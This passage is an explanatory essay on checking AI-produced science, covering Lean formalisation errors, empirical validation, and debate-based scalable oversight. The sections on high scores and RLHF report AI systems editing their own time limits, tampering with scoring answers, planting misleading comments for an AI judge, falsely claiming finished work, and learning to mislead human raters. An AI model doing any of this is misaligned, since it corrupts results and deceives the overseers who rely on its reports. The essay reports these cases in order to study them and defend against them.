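The proof of the Kepler conjecture contains a well-known example of a small slip that changes a statement. The conjecture concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres, such as oranges in a crate. No arrangement can fill more than π/√18 of space, which is about 74.05%. In a container of limited size, an arrangement can do slightly better near the edges, so the statement needs an allowance for them. For a ball of radius *r*, the density is at most

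π/√18 + c/r

Scharf pointed out in 2017 that the constant *c* depended on the packing, whereas the intended claim needs one *c* that works for every packing. Kallel and El Louadi use this case to show how much the order of a few words can matter:

- Intended: there is a constant *c* such that, for every packing, the bound holds.
- Weaker: for every packing, there is a constant *c* such that the bound holds.

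The difference is like that between "one key opens every door" and "every door has a key". Suppose *c* is 10 for all packings. In a ball of radius 1,000, the allowance is 10/1,000 = 0.01, so no packing can fill more than about 75.05% of the ball. Under the weaker statement, one packing might have *c* = 10 and another *c* = 10,000. For the second packing, the allowance in the same ball is 10, which tells us nothing because the density can't exceed 1 anyway. The ball would need a radius of 1,000,000 to bring the allowance down to 0.01, and some other packing might need an even larger ball.

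The weaker statement still implies that no packing's density can exceed π/√18 in the long run, because for any one packing, *c*/*r* shrinks to zero as the ball grows. But it doesn't give a guarantee that covers all packings at once.

Venturim, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *What Has Actually Been Proved?*, found a more damaging case of the same slip in a Lean project about sets of whole numbers with no three evenly spaced members, such as 5, 8 and 11. A theorem of this kind limits the size of such a set among the numbers up to *N* to roughly N × e^(−c × g(N)), where *g* grows slowly. The original theorem has one constant *c* for every set and every *N*, but the Lean statement lets *c* depend on both. Suppose a set contains half the numbers up to *N*. If *c* is chosen small enough to make the limit 0.6 × *N*, the set obeys it whether or not it contains three evenly spaced members. A small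 enough *c* also exists for any other set that leaves out at least one number, so the formal statement rules out almost nothing.

### How often statements are wrong, and how much there is to read

Several groups have counted such errors, though they counted different things:

| Collection | What people or programs found | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 50 theorems from the *Annals*, written and reviewed by people | Mistakes in 11 | 22% |
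| 3,604 formalised statements, mostly open conjectures | 511 corrections for misformalisation | 14 per 100 |
| About 10,000 problems in five test collections and their variants | 398 defects with machine-checked evidence | 4 per 100 |
| 290 OpenAI results from October that came with Lean code | About 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem | 13% |

Browning and colleagues' figure for conjectures counts corrections that people had already made, and one statement may have needed several. Ammanamanchi and colleagues' figure includes duplicate problems, and their programs could prove only the most blatant defects. The *Annals* rate may be the most telling, because careful, experienced people wrote those statements. But the theorems were chosen partly because they were easy to state in Lean, so the rate could be worse in subjects that are harder to state.

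OpenAI said only that the code in its 38 cases went with the papers, so these aren't misformalisations in the usual sense. In one paper, OpenAI claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960. Buzzard explains in the Xena post that the main theorem in the Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of that paper. He calls the corollary an impressive result in itself, but someone who saw "checked in Lean" beside the paper's title could easily think that Lean had checked the conjecture. Buzzard has no reason to think the remaining statements would fail a check, but people hadn't checked them yet.

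Doing them means reading only the statements and their definitions. In OpenAI's August release, most of the difficulty lay in the 218 local definitions, which were very unevenly spread:

| August statement | Local definitions |
|---|---|
| Spherical codes | 60 |
| Closest vector problem, related to cryptography | 40 |
| Connes's rigidity conjecture | 22 |
| Non-sofic groups | 3 |
| Multicolour Ramsey numbers | 3 |

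An expert could probably check the Ramsey statement quickly. For the closest vector problem, the reader would have to confirm that OpenAI's own definitions of a Turing machine (a standard mathematical model of a computer) and of the complexity class NP match the usual ones. If the definition of NP were slightly wrong, the theorem would be about something other than the problem's difficulty.

### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

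A group is a collection of symmetries that one can combine and undo. From any group, mathematicians can build its group von Neumann algebra, which usually loses some information about the group. In the early 1980s, Alain Connes conjectured that nothing is lost for groups that satisfy a rigidity condition called property (T) and the infinite conjugacy class (ICC) condition, so two different groups of this kind can't have the same algebra. ICC requires that for each element *g*, apart from the one that does nothing, there are infinitely many different elements of the form *hgh*⁻¹. In August, OpenAI published a Lean proof that an infinite family of such groups all have the same algebra.

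Within a day, a critique appeared claiming that OpenAI's groups do not satisfy ICC. A mathematician at OpenAI publicly rebutted it, and other people found an apparent mistake in the critique's group theory. The critique also looked machine-generated, and the institution named on it seemed to exist only as a website. Kallel and El Louadi wrote that, throughout this dispute, no qualified specialist had publicly read the formal statement and explained what it means.

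They think reading the statement wouldn't have been enough, because the dispute was about whether certain lemmas apply to the groups OpenAI constructed. That is hard to reconcile with their own description of the code, in which the formal theorem explicitly includes ICC and defines it in the standard way. If Lean accepts a proof that groups with this property exist, then they exist, however odd the construction looks, unless the checker has a bug. The kernel's check had therefore already refuted the critique's main charge.

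That still left open whether the formal theorem matched the conjecture. OpenAI's definition of property (T), for example, tests a group only against spaces at the same level of the system Lean uses to track size. The standard definition has no such restriction. The restriction may make no difference, but a specialist would have to decide that.

The case against the conjecture no longer depends on that decision. *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity* (Zhou, 2026) disproves it with a different pair of groups, constructed with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, and describes OpenAI's groups as satisfying both conditions. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reported in September that nobody had independently reproduced OpenAI's stronger theorem about an infinite family. The one assessment of that proof in the review found the construction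 sound. *Lean Pool* (2026), an archive of formal proofs, lists a conditional formalisation of Zhou's counterexample, which assumes some results without proving them.

Sienicki and Sienicki also describe a false alarm about another August result. A reviewer thought a formula had a condition the wrong way round, but the software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped a bar over one symbol. The bar changes the symbol's meaning from the chance of success to the chance of failure. The reviewer's objection was correct for the extracted formula, but not for the one OpenAI had published.

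### When the theorem is proved but the paper has a different proof

Even when a formal statement exactly matches the main claim, the written proof can differ from the formal one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, found this in OpenAI's proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down. One estimate in the paper controls a function's first *m* derivatives (its rates of change, their rates of change, and so on) using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs *m* + 5.

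The gap comes from an infinite sum. In the paper, the terms of the sum shrink like 1/*k*³, which is just fast enough for the total to stay finite in two dimensions. In the Lean proof, they shrink like 1/*k*⁴, which leaves more margin but requires one more derivative. The Lean result is therefore weaker, because it assumes more to reach the same conclusion. Bastounis and colleagues also found that, for one estimate about pressure, the Lean code has a different bound from the paper and proves it by a different argument.

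So OpenAI claims more in the paper than the Lean code proves. The breakdown theorem is unaffected, because Lean checked a complete proof of it that uses only the weaker estimates. The paper's stronger estimate has no Lean proof. It may well be true, and Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. But researchers who want to use the *m* + 4 version can't rely on the Lean code as evidence for it.

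A much simpler example shows how a wrong written proof can lead to a correct formal one. Bastounis and colleagues gave an AI system a written proof that the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof used the wrong factorisation, (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the system used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. Lean correctly accepted that proof, but anyone who took this as approval of the written argument would have been misled.

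Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, and that the task is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will stop. This rules out a perfect translator for all texts, but it doesn't show that translation usually fails on ordinary papers. It also gives no reason to expect people to do better, since they can't solve the general problem either.

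Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, told Cole (2026), in *Millennium Prize Problems Status Update*, that mistakes in stating problems are serious, but that he worries less about mismatches in the argument if the result stands. This is reasonable for someone who needs only the theorem, but anyone who wants to reuse a method from the paper or cite one of its lemmas needs to know whether Lean has checked that part too.

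Some mathematicians now state the limits of their computer-checked proofs. *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) comes with about 240,000 lines of Lean, which certify a central statement but not every detail of the written proof. The formal theorem includes results from older papers as assumptions, so readers can see exactly what it takes for granted. *Kaplansky's conjectures fail for torsion-free hyperbolic groups in positive characteristic* (2026) includes a table that matches each formalised statement to its Lean code, and a list of the lemmas, constants and whole sections that are not formalised. Such a list takes little effort to write and saves each reader from having to work out what the Lean code leaves out.

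### Tools that compare papers with code

LeanTrail, the tool that Venturim and colleagues built, produces a similar list automatically. It extracts each definition, lemma and theorem from a paper and selects up to 20 possible counterparts in the Lean code. A language model then judges whether any of them has the same meaning. Separately, an ordinary program traces each proof's dependencies to look for a hidden "sorry". The model isn't given the result of that search, so even if it misjudges a statement's meaning, it can't make an unfinished proof count as finished.

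LeanTrail gives each item one of five labels, from "Formalized" to "Missing". The researchers tested it on 98 items from three projects, against labels that two people had agreed on. It chose the right label for 91.8% of items with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge, and for 92.5% with GPT-6 Sol. However, half of the items were missing from the code, and missing items are fairly easy to recognise.

When the tool reported an item as fully formalised, it was wrong 17.9% of the time with Gemini and never with GPT-6 Sol. But GPT-6 Sol recognised only about half of the fully formalised items, because it rejected others over harmless differences such as a rounded number. For an audit, a judge that is too strict is better than one that is too lenient, since a false alarm takes some of an expert's time while a false "Formalized" may go unnoticed. Only seven items in the test were fully formalised, so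 these rates could be quite different on a larger sample.

Mickus and Petkevičius designed ProofVMM, a scheme for grading individual claims. Level 0 is an ordinary written proof. Level 1 is a Lean statement without a proof, level 2 adds a proof that still relies on unfinished parts, and level 3 requires a complete proof that uses only standard axioms. Level 4 requires the claim to meet Mathlib's standards and pass review by its maintainers.

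Each claim gets two scores. The first rates the state of the proof, and the second, the credited score, rates what the claim deserves credit for once someone has compared the statement with the original. If an AI system proves the earlier inequality, √(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2, only for *a* and *b* of at least 1, the proof can reach level 3, but the credited score is 0 because the theorem no longer covers numbers such as ½.

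Mickus and Petkevičius tried the scheme on ten linked projects about multiplying large whole numbers faster. Five were labelled "Proved" with nothing left open, but only three of those established their claim in full. The other two covered fixed numerical cases. In a separate session, an AI system produced 21 theorems that Lean accepted, but none brought the target any closer, so counting accepted theorems would have overstated the progress made.

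### What Lean found in human proofs

Formalisation can also expose mistakes in work that people wrote and reviewed. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the building blocks of finite groups. It consists of several infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups, the largest of which is the Monster. About 100 mathematicians proved that the list is complete, in more than 500 articles totalling roughly 15,000 pages.

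In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a Lean proof of the whole classification. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, and the proof has about 43.1 million lines. The work turned up many small problems in the published articles, such as typos, wrong table entries and missing assumptions. Axiom lists 34 more noteworthy departures from the published record. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* gives a different count, 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 papers, and reports that independent experts are satisfied with the formalisation.

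The most substantial problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important step in the classification. A published argument for it was flawed (Cook 2026, *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*), but Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved the theorem by another route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

This gives some support to both sides of the old dispute about why people trust theorems. Decades of reading, teaching and reuse had led mathematicians to the right conclusion about the classification, as De Millo, Lipton and Perlis would have expected. But the same process left dozens of errors in print, including one in a proof that the rest of the argument needed. Lean can also end long waits for confirmation. In 2013 Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes, but the argument had problems, and the corrected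 version grew to more than 500 pages. A formal proof confirmed the result in November 2026.

People still need to check the statement of the classification. Mathlib lacks definitions of most sporadic groups, so the formal statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions from an AI-written library. Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked them carefully. He regards the proof as by far the strongest evidence that the definitions are right. If the definition of the Monster described some other group, the real Monster would be missing from the list, so the statement would be false and no valid proof could exist.

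That reasoning catches any group missing from the list, but not groups that don't belong on it. If a definition were loose enough to admit such groups, the claim that every finite simple group is on the list would still be true, and easier to prove. To rule that out, a specialist would have to read the 5,600 lines of definitions, but not the 43.1 million lines of proof.

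## Checking AI results that depend on experiments and data

People have to rely on measurements to learn whether a drug saves lives or where a hurricane will land, because no mathematical proof can show either. Luck, bias or faulty equipment can make measurements misleading, so researchers check an empirical claim in several steps. AI can speed up some of these steps much more than others.

### From a prediction to a trial

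Suppose again that an AI system proposes a compound for a deadly infection. Before collecting any data, researchers should write down what they expect, what they will measure and how they will analyse it. This takes hours or days, and AI can do most of the drafting. A useless drug has about a 1 in 20 chance of passing a single test at the usual 5% threshold. Without a fixed plan, someone could try 20 independent analyses and report the best one, which would give the useless drug a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of appearing to work. An AI agent can try hundreds of analyses in an afternoon, so a fixed plan matters even more than it did when people did the analysing.

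The next step is to test the system on data it has not seen, because it can do well on its training data just by memorising them. If suitable data already exist, this test is cheap. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested weather models on 178 tropical cyclones from years after the models' training data ended. Generating one set of forecasts took more than 6,000 hours on H100 chips, which would cost about $15,000 at $2.50 an hour. If no suitable data exist, researchers have to wait for new measurements, however fast their computers are.

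An independent group then repeats the experiment with its own materials and equipment. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which finished in 2021, took eight years to repeat 50 experiments, at an average cost of about $53,000 each. AI can write the protocol and analyse the results, but cells still need time to grow.

A treatment also needs trials in people. Moore and colleagues estimated in 2018 that the median cost of a trial supporting approval of a new drug in the United States was $19 million. As Amodei points out, small benefits take large trials to detect. For example, if 20% of untreated patients die and the drug halves that to 10%, a trial needs about 400 patients for an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. If the drug only reduces deaths to 18%, the trial needs about 12,000. AI could make trials much cheaper by finding better drugs, and it could help hospitals recruit patients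 faster, but measuring five-year survival would still take five years.

### How many positive results are true?

A positive result is weaker evidence than it looks when most tested hypotheses are false. Suppose AI proposes 1,000 hypotheses, of which 5% are true. Each test detects a true effect 80% of the time (80% power) and wrongly passes a false hypothesis 5% of the time (a 5% threshold).

| Stage | True hypotheses | False hypotheses | Share that are true |
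|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| After one test | 40 | about 48 | 46% |
| After one independent replication | 32 | about 2 | 93% |

Fewer than half of the positive results are true after the first test, even though nobody cheated or made a mistake. One replication raises the share to about 93%, but it also screens out eight more true hypotheses.

Researchers could instead use a stricter threshold, such as 0.5%, from the start. About 89% of the positive results would then be true, but keeping the same power would take about 70% more data in each of the 1,000 tests. Replicating only the 88 positive results adds less than 9% to the number of tests, so it requires much less extra data.

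Replication also guards against errors that are not due to chance, provided that the second group is independent. If half of the 48 false positives came from a contaminated cell line, and the second laboratory used the same cells, those 24 would pass again. Only about 56% of the replicated results would then be true. Two laboratories that use the same AI system to analyse their data could similarly share a fault.

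Nobody knows what share of AI-generated hypotheses is true, and it surely differs between fields. Large projects have found low replication rates for research by humans too. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite rates of 36% in psychology and 61% in experimental economics.

Now suppose AI raises the number of hypotheses to 10,000 a year while laboratories can still run only 88 replications. The first round of tests would produce about 875 positive results, and 787 of them would go unreplicated. About 430 of those would be false, whereas previously no false positive went unreplicated. The literature would contain more true findings than ever, but more than half of its unreplicated findings would be false.

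This is most likely to happen where the data already exist, as in genetic databases or health records, because an AI system can test thousands of hypotheses on them without laboratory work. Where the first test of each hypothesis needs a laboratory, laboratory time also limits how many hypotheses the system can test, as in the earlier bottleneck formula.

The share of positive results that are true also depends on how good the hypotheses are. If 20% of the hypotheses AI picks are true, 80% of positive results are true after a single test. If only 1% are true, the figure is 14%, and a successful replication raises it only to about 72%. An AI system that proposes fewer but better hypotheses could therefore do more for science than one that proposes many weaker ones.

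### Hurricanes provide quick checks

Hurricane forecasting is one of the easiest empirical fields in which to check AI. A forecaster publishes a storm's expected path in advance, so nobody can adjust the prediction afterwards. The actual path is known within days, without anyone having to pay for an experiment.

Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that, on average, its model's three-day forecasts are as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. Google DeepMind estimates that an improvement of this size would usually take about a decade. The model learned from almost 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and records of nearly 5,000 storms. It can produce a 15-day forecast in less than a minute on one Google AI chip, so forecasters can run 1,000 forecasts of the same storm and see how often a rare outcome occurs.

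That comparison used storms from 2023 and 2024, whose paths were already known. A test on live forecasts is harder to get wrong by accident. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that, up to 6 September 2026, the model's errors in predicting storm tracks five days ahead were as much as 30% smaller than those of the US National Hurricane Center. Its forecasts of storm strength were about as accurate as the centre's, and a forecasting aid that combines and corrects several models did better than both.

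Hurricane Isaias tested the models again in October. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models, which simulate the physics of the atmosphere, initially forecast that the storm would head towards Louisiana. It came ashore at Destin, Florida. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) describes an analysis by the company HurriLab in which Google DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours three days ahead, while the leading physics-based systems were at least a day late.

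A model could forecast a single storm well by luck, and there aren't many storms to test it on. The Atlantic had ten named storms and only one hurricane in 2026, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), and the eastern Pacific had another 20 named storms. Forecasters update their predictions every six hours, so a week-long storm provides 28 forecasts. But these aren't independent tests, because a model that misjudges the winds steering a storm will probably be wrong about it all week.

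Chalumeau and colleagues, who work mostly at the French research institute INRIA and the insurer AXA, compared models storm by storm. On 41 storms from 2025, Google DeepMind's FGN model predicted location better than Europe's main physics-based system in about 90% of cases. If each storm were a coin toss between the two systems, FGN would win 37 or more of the 41 only about once in 20 million tries. James Franklin, who compiled Lowry's season figures, and Wallace Hogsett, who founded HurriLab, are co-authors of Google DeepMind's paper, so their figures are not fully independent. But the figures agree with a test by outsiders, and the storms' actual paths are public, so other people can repeat the comparison.

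The same study found that FGN locates the strongest winds more accurately than the physics-based system but tends to underestimate their strength, a weakness that average scores don't show. The problem was worse in Europe's own AI model, whose 2025 forecasts of storm strength were less accurate than assuming typical conditions. In August 2026 its developers introduced a correction that cut the error to a third of what it had been in tests on the previous year's storms. In a field where results take longer to check, a fault like this might have gone unnoticed for a decade.

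Frequent checks can make a result trustworthy before anyone understands it. Meteorologists thought that accurate forecasts of a storm's strength required very fine detail, but Google DeepMind's model produces them with data points 28 kilometres apart. Checks have verified its accuracy, but even its developers cannot yet explain how it achieves this. People are therefore less able to predict when it might fail, for example in a climate unlike the one in its training data.

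### Laboratory discoveries take longer to check

On 19 May 2026, *Nature* published papers about two AI systems that propose biomedical hypotheses: Co-Scientist from Google and Robin from the research organisation FutureHouse. Each system consists of several AI agents that do different tasks. According to Clinical Laboratory International, Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine thinks laboratories are starting to use AI at every stage of discovery.

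Google's team, Gottweis, Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, tried their system on three problems, and Robin's team tried theirs on one:

| Problem | What the AI system proposed | What people tested |
|---|---|---|
| Acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer | Existing drugs that might also work against it | Researchers treated cancer cells with some of the drugs |
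| Liver fibrosis, a scarring of the liver | New targets for drugs that change how genes are switched on and off | Gary Peltz's laboratory at Stanford used small clusters of human liver cells |
| How certain pieces of DNA spread between bacterial species | They use parts of different viruses to get into new hosts | A team at Imperial College London had already found this but had not published it |
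| Dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness | Ripasudil, a drug already in clinical use | FutureHouse's team treated human retinal cells |

The bacterial case is the closest to a test on unseen data, because the experimental answer was still unpublished, though earlier papers by the same team may contain hints. The case also shows only that the system could reach an answer people had already found, while the other three cases produced proposals that needed new experiments.

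Robin did more than make the initial proposal, though people did the laboratory work. It first suggested helping cells at the back of the eye clear away waste, then picked drugs that might do this. After the first experiments, it analysed the data and proposed a follow-up to measure which genes the treated cells were using. According to Scripps AI Enablement's *Robin (FutureHouse)*, this follow-up pointed to a gene called ABCA1 as a possible mechanism and drug target. Robin also produced every analysis and figure in the paper's main text.

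These results don't show that ripasudil helps patients see, because cells in a dish have no immune system, no liver to break the drug down and no vision to measure. Nature Asia notes that such treatments would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials. Robin's makers acknowledge this too, and told The Scientist that the discovery was not yet a "move-37" moment, referring to a famously original move by the Go program AlphaGo. They also said that, as far as they knew, nobody else had proposed this class of drugs for dry macular degeneration.

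The people who ran the experiments also lacked the independence that replication requires. Peltz and the leaders of the Imperial team are co-authors of the Co-Scientist paper, and Robin's developers tested Robin's idea themselves. This is normal for a first paper, but it means the results count as the first test in the earlier calculation. A reader would also want to know how many proposals failed or never reached a laboratory, since one success out of three means much more than one out of three hundred.

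*Nature* received the Co-Scientist paper on 20 March 2025 and accepted it nearly fourteen months later, on 11 May 2026. An entire Atlantic hurricane season began and ended in that time. A trial that showed whether ripasudil preserves sight in people with dry macular degeneration would take even longer, because the disease usually worsens over years.

### High scores without the science

Researchers usually give an automated system a score to improve, such as accuracy on a test or the number of experiments that succeed. The system may raise the score without doing the research. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour by AI systems, several of which concern research tools.

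The AI Scientist was a system that ran machine-learning experiments and wrote papers about them. Its developers set a time limit for each experiment, but when one ran too long, the system sometimes edited the limit instead of making its code faster. Another system, FunSearch, made real progress on an old problem in mathematics, but some of its programs interfered with the stored answer that the scoring software used for comparison. Anyone looking only at the scores would have counted these as successes.

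Using a second AI system as a judge does not always prevent this. In one project, an AI model wrote programming puzzles and another sorted them by the skills they required. The first model began adding comments claiming that simple puzzles needed advanced skills, and the second model repeated the claims. The collection looked diverse but contained mostly trivial code. The researchers fixed this by hiding the comments from the second model, so it had to sort the puzzles by their code.

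An AI can also be rewarded for the wrong thing in physical experiments. An AI controller for an experimental fusion reactor held the hot plasma steady, which physicists had doubted was possible. It used magnetic coils meant for another purpose, which strained the machine so much that the physicists asked the team never to use that method again. The result was real, but nobody had told the system to protect the equipment. Its developers removed those coils from its control and retrained it, and it still kept the plasma stable.

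These stories show what can happen but not how often, because Dharna and colleagues chose them for being surprising. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a study that gives a better idea of how often a related problem occurs, in which AI agents wrongly report that they have finished. It tested agents on 97 complete scientific workflows, and the best agent finished 20. In one widely used setup, three quarters of the failed runs ended with a message saying the work was complete, so someone reading only the final messages would have been badly misled. The models were older than the leading ones of late 2026, so current rates may be lower.

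An odd result can also be correct. In 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program to design experiments with entangled photons, and expected it to reach at most nine dimensions of entanglement. The program found a way to reach ten. After several days of discussion, Krenn worked out that the program had rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s and applied it in a new way. Other groups later confirmed related predictions in the laboratory. It would have been careless to accept the result or dismiss it as a bug without investigating, and dismissing it would have lost a discovery.

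Dharna and colleagues recommend the checks that science already uses, which are replication, proof, experiment and expert scrutiny. These work best when the AI system cannot influence them. For example, a developer can keep the test data and scoring code on a separate machine, and an outside laboratory can measure something that was never part of the score.

### More papers than reviewers can read

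Journals and conferences ask experts to review papers before publication, but reviewers rarely repeat the experiments. In controlled trials that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors or weaknesses that researchers had deliberately put into a manuscript, and training helped little.

Jedlička cites an estimate of about 80,000 AI-related publications in the natural sciences in 2025, over a quarter more than in 2024. Early studies associate detected use of generative AI with 36% to 60% more preprints, which are papers posted before review. If reviewers now spend four hours on each paper, the same increase in papers with no new reviewers would leave them two and a half to three hours for each.

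Some reviewers are letting AI write their reviews. Pangram Labs, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, examined about 75,800 reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, one of the largest machine learning conferences, and classed 21% as entirely AI-written. Detection software makes mistakes, and a reviewer may have read the paper carefully before asking AI to write up the comments. But an author who gets an AI-written review can't tell whether any person has thought about the work.

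Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, describe institutions receiving AI-generated manuscripts faster than people can evaluate them. Invented citations have become common enough for the preprint server arXiv to publicise sanctions. Jimenez and colleagues also worry about a cycle in which false results enter the literature, and later AI systems learn from them and repeat them in new papers. Each repetition could look like independent support for the false result.

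Individual researchers still have good reasons to use AI. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Hao and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI in their research published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI use was associated with a range of topics about 4.6% narrower across science as a whole, and with 22% less engagement between scientists.

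These figures don't prove that AI caused the differences, since ambitious or well-funded scientists may adopt new tools sooner. Most of the papers also predate AI agents that could carry out whole projects. A plausible explanation for the pattern is that AI works best where there are plenty of data, so researchers who use it may concentrate on the same well-studied questions. More papers on those questions would help with replication if the groups worked independently, but much less if they used the same data and models.

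### Can AI reviewers help?

One argument for AI reviewers is that few human reviewers have time to rerun a paper's calculations. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a 2018 study in which researchers requested the data and code behind a random sample of 204 *Science* papers and could reproduce the results of only 26% of them. An AI agent can attempt this work on every submission, including the tedious parts.

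According to the same review, several tests suggest how well AI can check results. One agent tried to reproduce selected calculations from 111 published papers in computational physics and raised substantive concerns about roughly two fifths of the papers. Some of those concerns may be mistaken, but human reviewers had already passed these papers. In another test, automated checkers found nearly all the failures that researchers had planted in experiments, if they could see logs of what the code had done. They were worse at noticing when a paper's description didn't match its code. Agents that reviewed student projects reliably caught technical problems but missed problems of interpretation and context.

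Some AI reviewers also favour text written by the same model, and authors can manipulate them with instructions hidden in a manuscript. Adding more AI reviewers helps less when they are similar models, because they make similar mistakes. If each reviewer finds 30% of the errors, two independent reviewers would find about 51% and nine would find about 96% (1 − 0.7⁹). But one panel of nine AI judges made the same mistakes so often that it was worth only about two independent votes. An AI reviewer therefore adds most alongside a person or another system that tends to miss different errors.

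AI could sensibly rerun the calculations, check the citations and compare the paper with its code, while people judge whether the experiment answers its intended question. AI systems that criticise one another might eventually take over more of that judgement.

But even a perfect reviewer would miss most of the false results in the earlier calculation. About 48 of the 950 false hypotheses passed their first test by luck. The papers reporting them could have sound methods, correct statistics and honest data. Neither a person nor an AI system would find an error in such papers, and only new data would show that the results were wrong.

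## Using AI to help people check AI

Often neither a proof checker nor an experiment can settle whether an AI system's answer is right, so people have to judge its argument. If they can't follow the argument, they need help, and the most capable helper may be another AI system, which can also be wrong or one-sided. Methods that let people judge AI work they couldn't judge unaided are called scalable oversight.

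### When training rewards approval

Developers already rely on human judgment to train AI. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developer trains the first model to earn high predicted ratings. If the raters overlook certain mistakes, the training rewards answers that contain them.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens under ordinary training. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write short programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program. Training barely improved the models' work, but it made people much more likely to approve work that was wrong:

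| Task and training reward | Wrong work approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward based on human judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a reward based on chatbot users' preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, with a reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues trained models by rewarding programs that passed the two simplest tests available, because people in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. After training, even wrong programs could pass every test that a judge wrote. The code was also harder to read, and judges made more mistakes even though they spent slightly longer on it. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

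These were small models, and the judges were short of time. But *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a stronger model with an AI judge. The researchers trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, using the weaker Flash Lite as the judge. As training went on, the judge approved more answers while fewer of them were right, which is known as reward hacking. The researchers could see this because they had the correct answers, which nobody has for an open research question.

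### Two AI systems and a judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed giving a second AI system a reason to expose the first one's mistakes. The game works as follows:

1. Two AI systems see a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.
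5. One system's win is the other's loss.

A developer can train a single model by having it argue both sides of a debate many times. The trained model can then answer questions without holding a debate each time.

Debate depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, an opponent would usually expose a false answer, so the best strategy would be to tell the truth. Irving and colleagues present the claim as a hypothesis to test, and expect whether it holds to depend on the question and the judge.

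A debate can be short because it follows only one line of argument. Suppose an AI system claims that a drug is safe for people with kidney disease and cites a trial. Its opponent might reply that the trial excluded these patients, and the judge would only have to check the trial's entry rules. This works less well when a conclusion rests on many pieces of weak evidence, since one bad study out of twelve may not change the conclusion. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a point only for being overconfident.

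### What a second debater adds

To study debate mathematically, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a fast computer program. "Fast" means that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. They then compare three sets of problems:

- **P** contains the problems that the judge can solve alone, such as multiplying two numbers.
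- **NP** contains the problems where a "yes" answer has a proof that the judge can check, as a completed grid proves that a sudoku has a solution. With one adviser to supply the proof, the judge can settle these problems.
- **PSPACE** contains the problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. An example is working out which player can force a win in a board game with a limit on the number of turns. With two debaters who play perfectly, the judge can settle these too.

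The board game shows why the second debater helps. To prove that an opening move wins, a single adviser would have to cover every possible reply at every turn. If the opponent has 30 choices each time, five replies give 30⁵, or about 24 million, lines of play. In a debate, the opponent chooses the reply most likely to refute the opening move, so the judge watches only one game. If both sides play perfectly, the player who could force a win will win that game.

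Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from a few pixels. With six pixels, its accuracy was 59.4% without a debate and 88.9% when two debaters chose the pixels. The lying debater had to commit to a wrong digit in advance, and did much better without this rule. The judge saw only pixels and couldn't be swayed by rhetoric, so the result doesn't show how well people would judge an argument in words.

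### Finding one wrong step in a million

Suppose a computation starts from a known number and applies the same simple rule a million times. Two AI debaters, Alice and Bob, disagree about the final number. At one second per step, a person would need more than eleven days of nonstop work to repeat the computation.

Instead, the judge asks Alice for the number after 500,000 steps. If Bob agrees with her, they must disagree about something in the second half. If he doesn't, they already disagree about the first half, because both accept the starting number. Either way, they now have 500,000 steps that begin with a number they agree on and end with one they don't. The judge then asks for the number halfway through those steps, and repeats the process:

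| Halvings | Most steps still in dispute |
|---|---|
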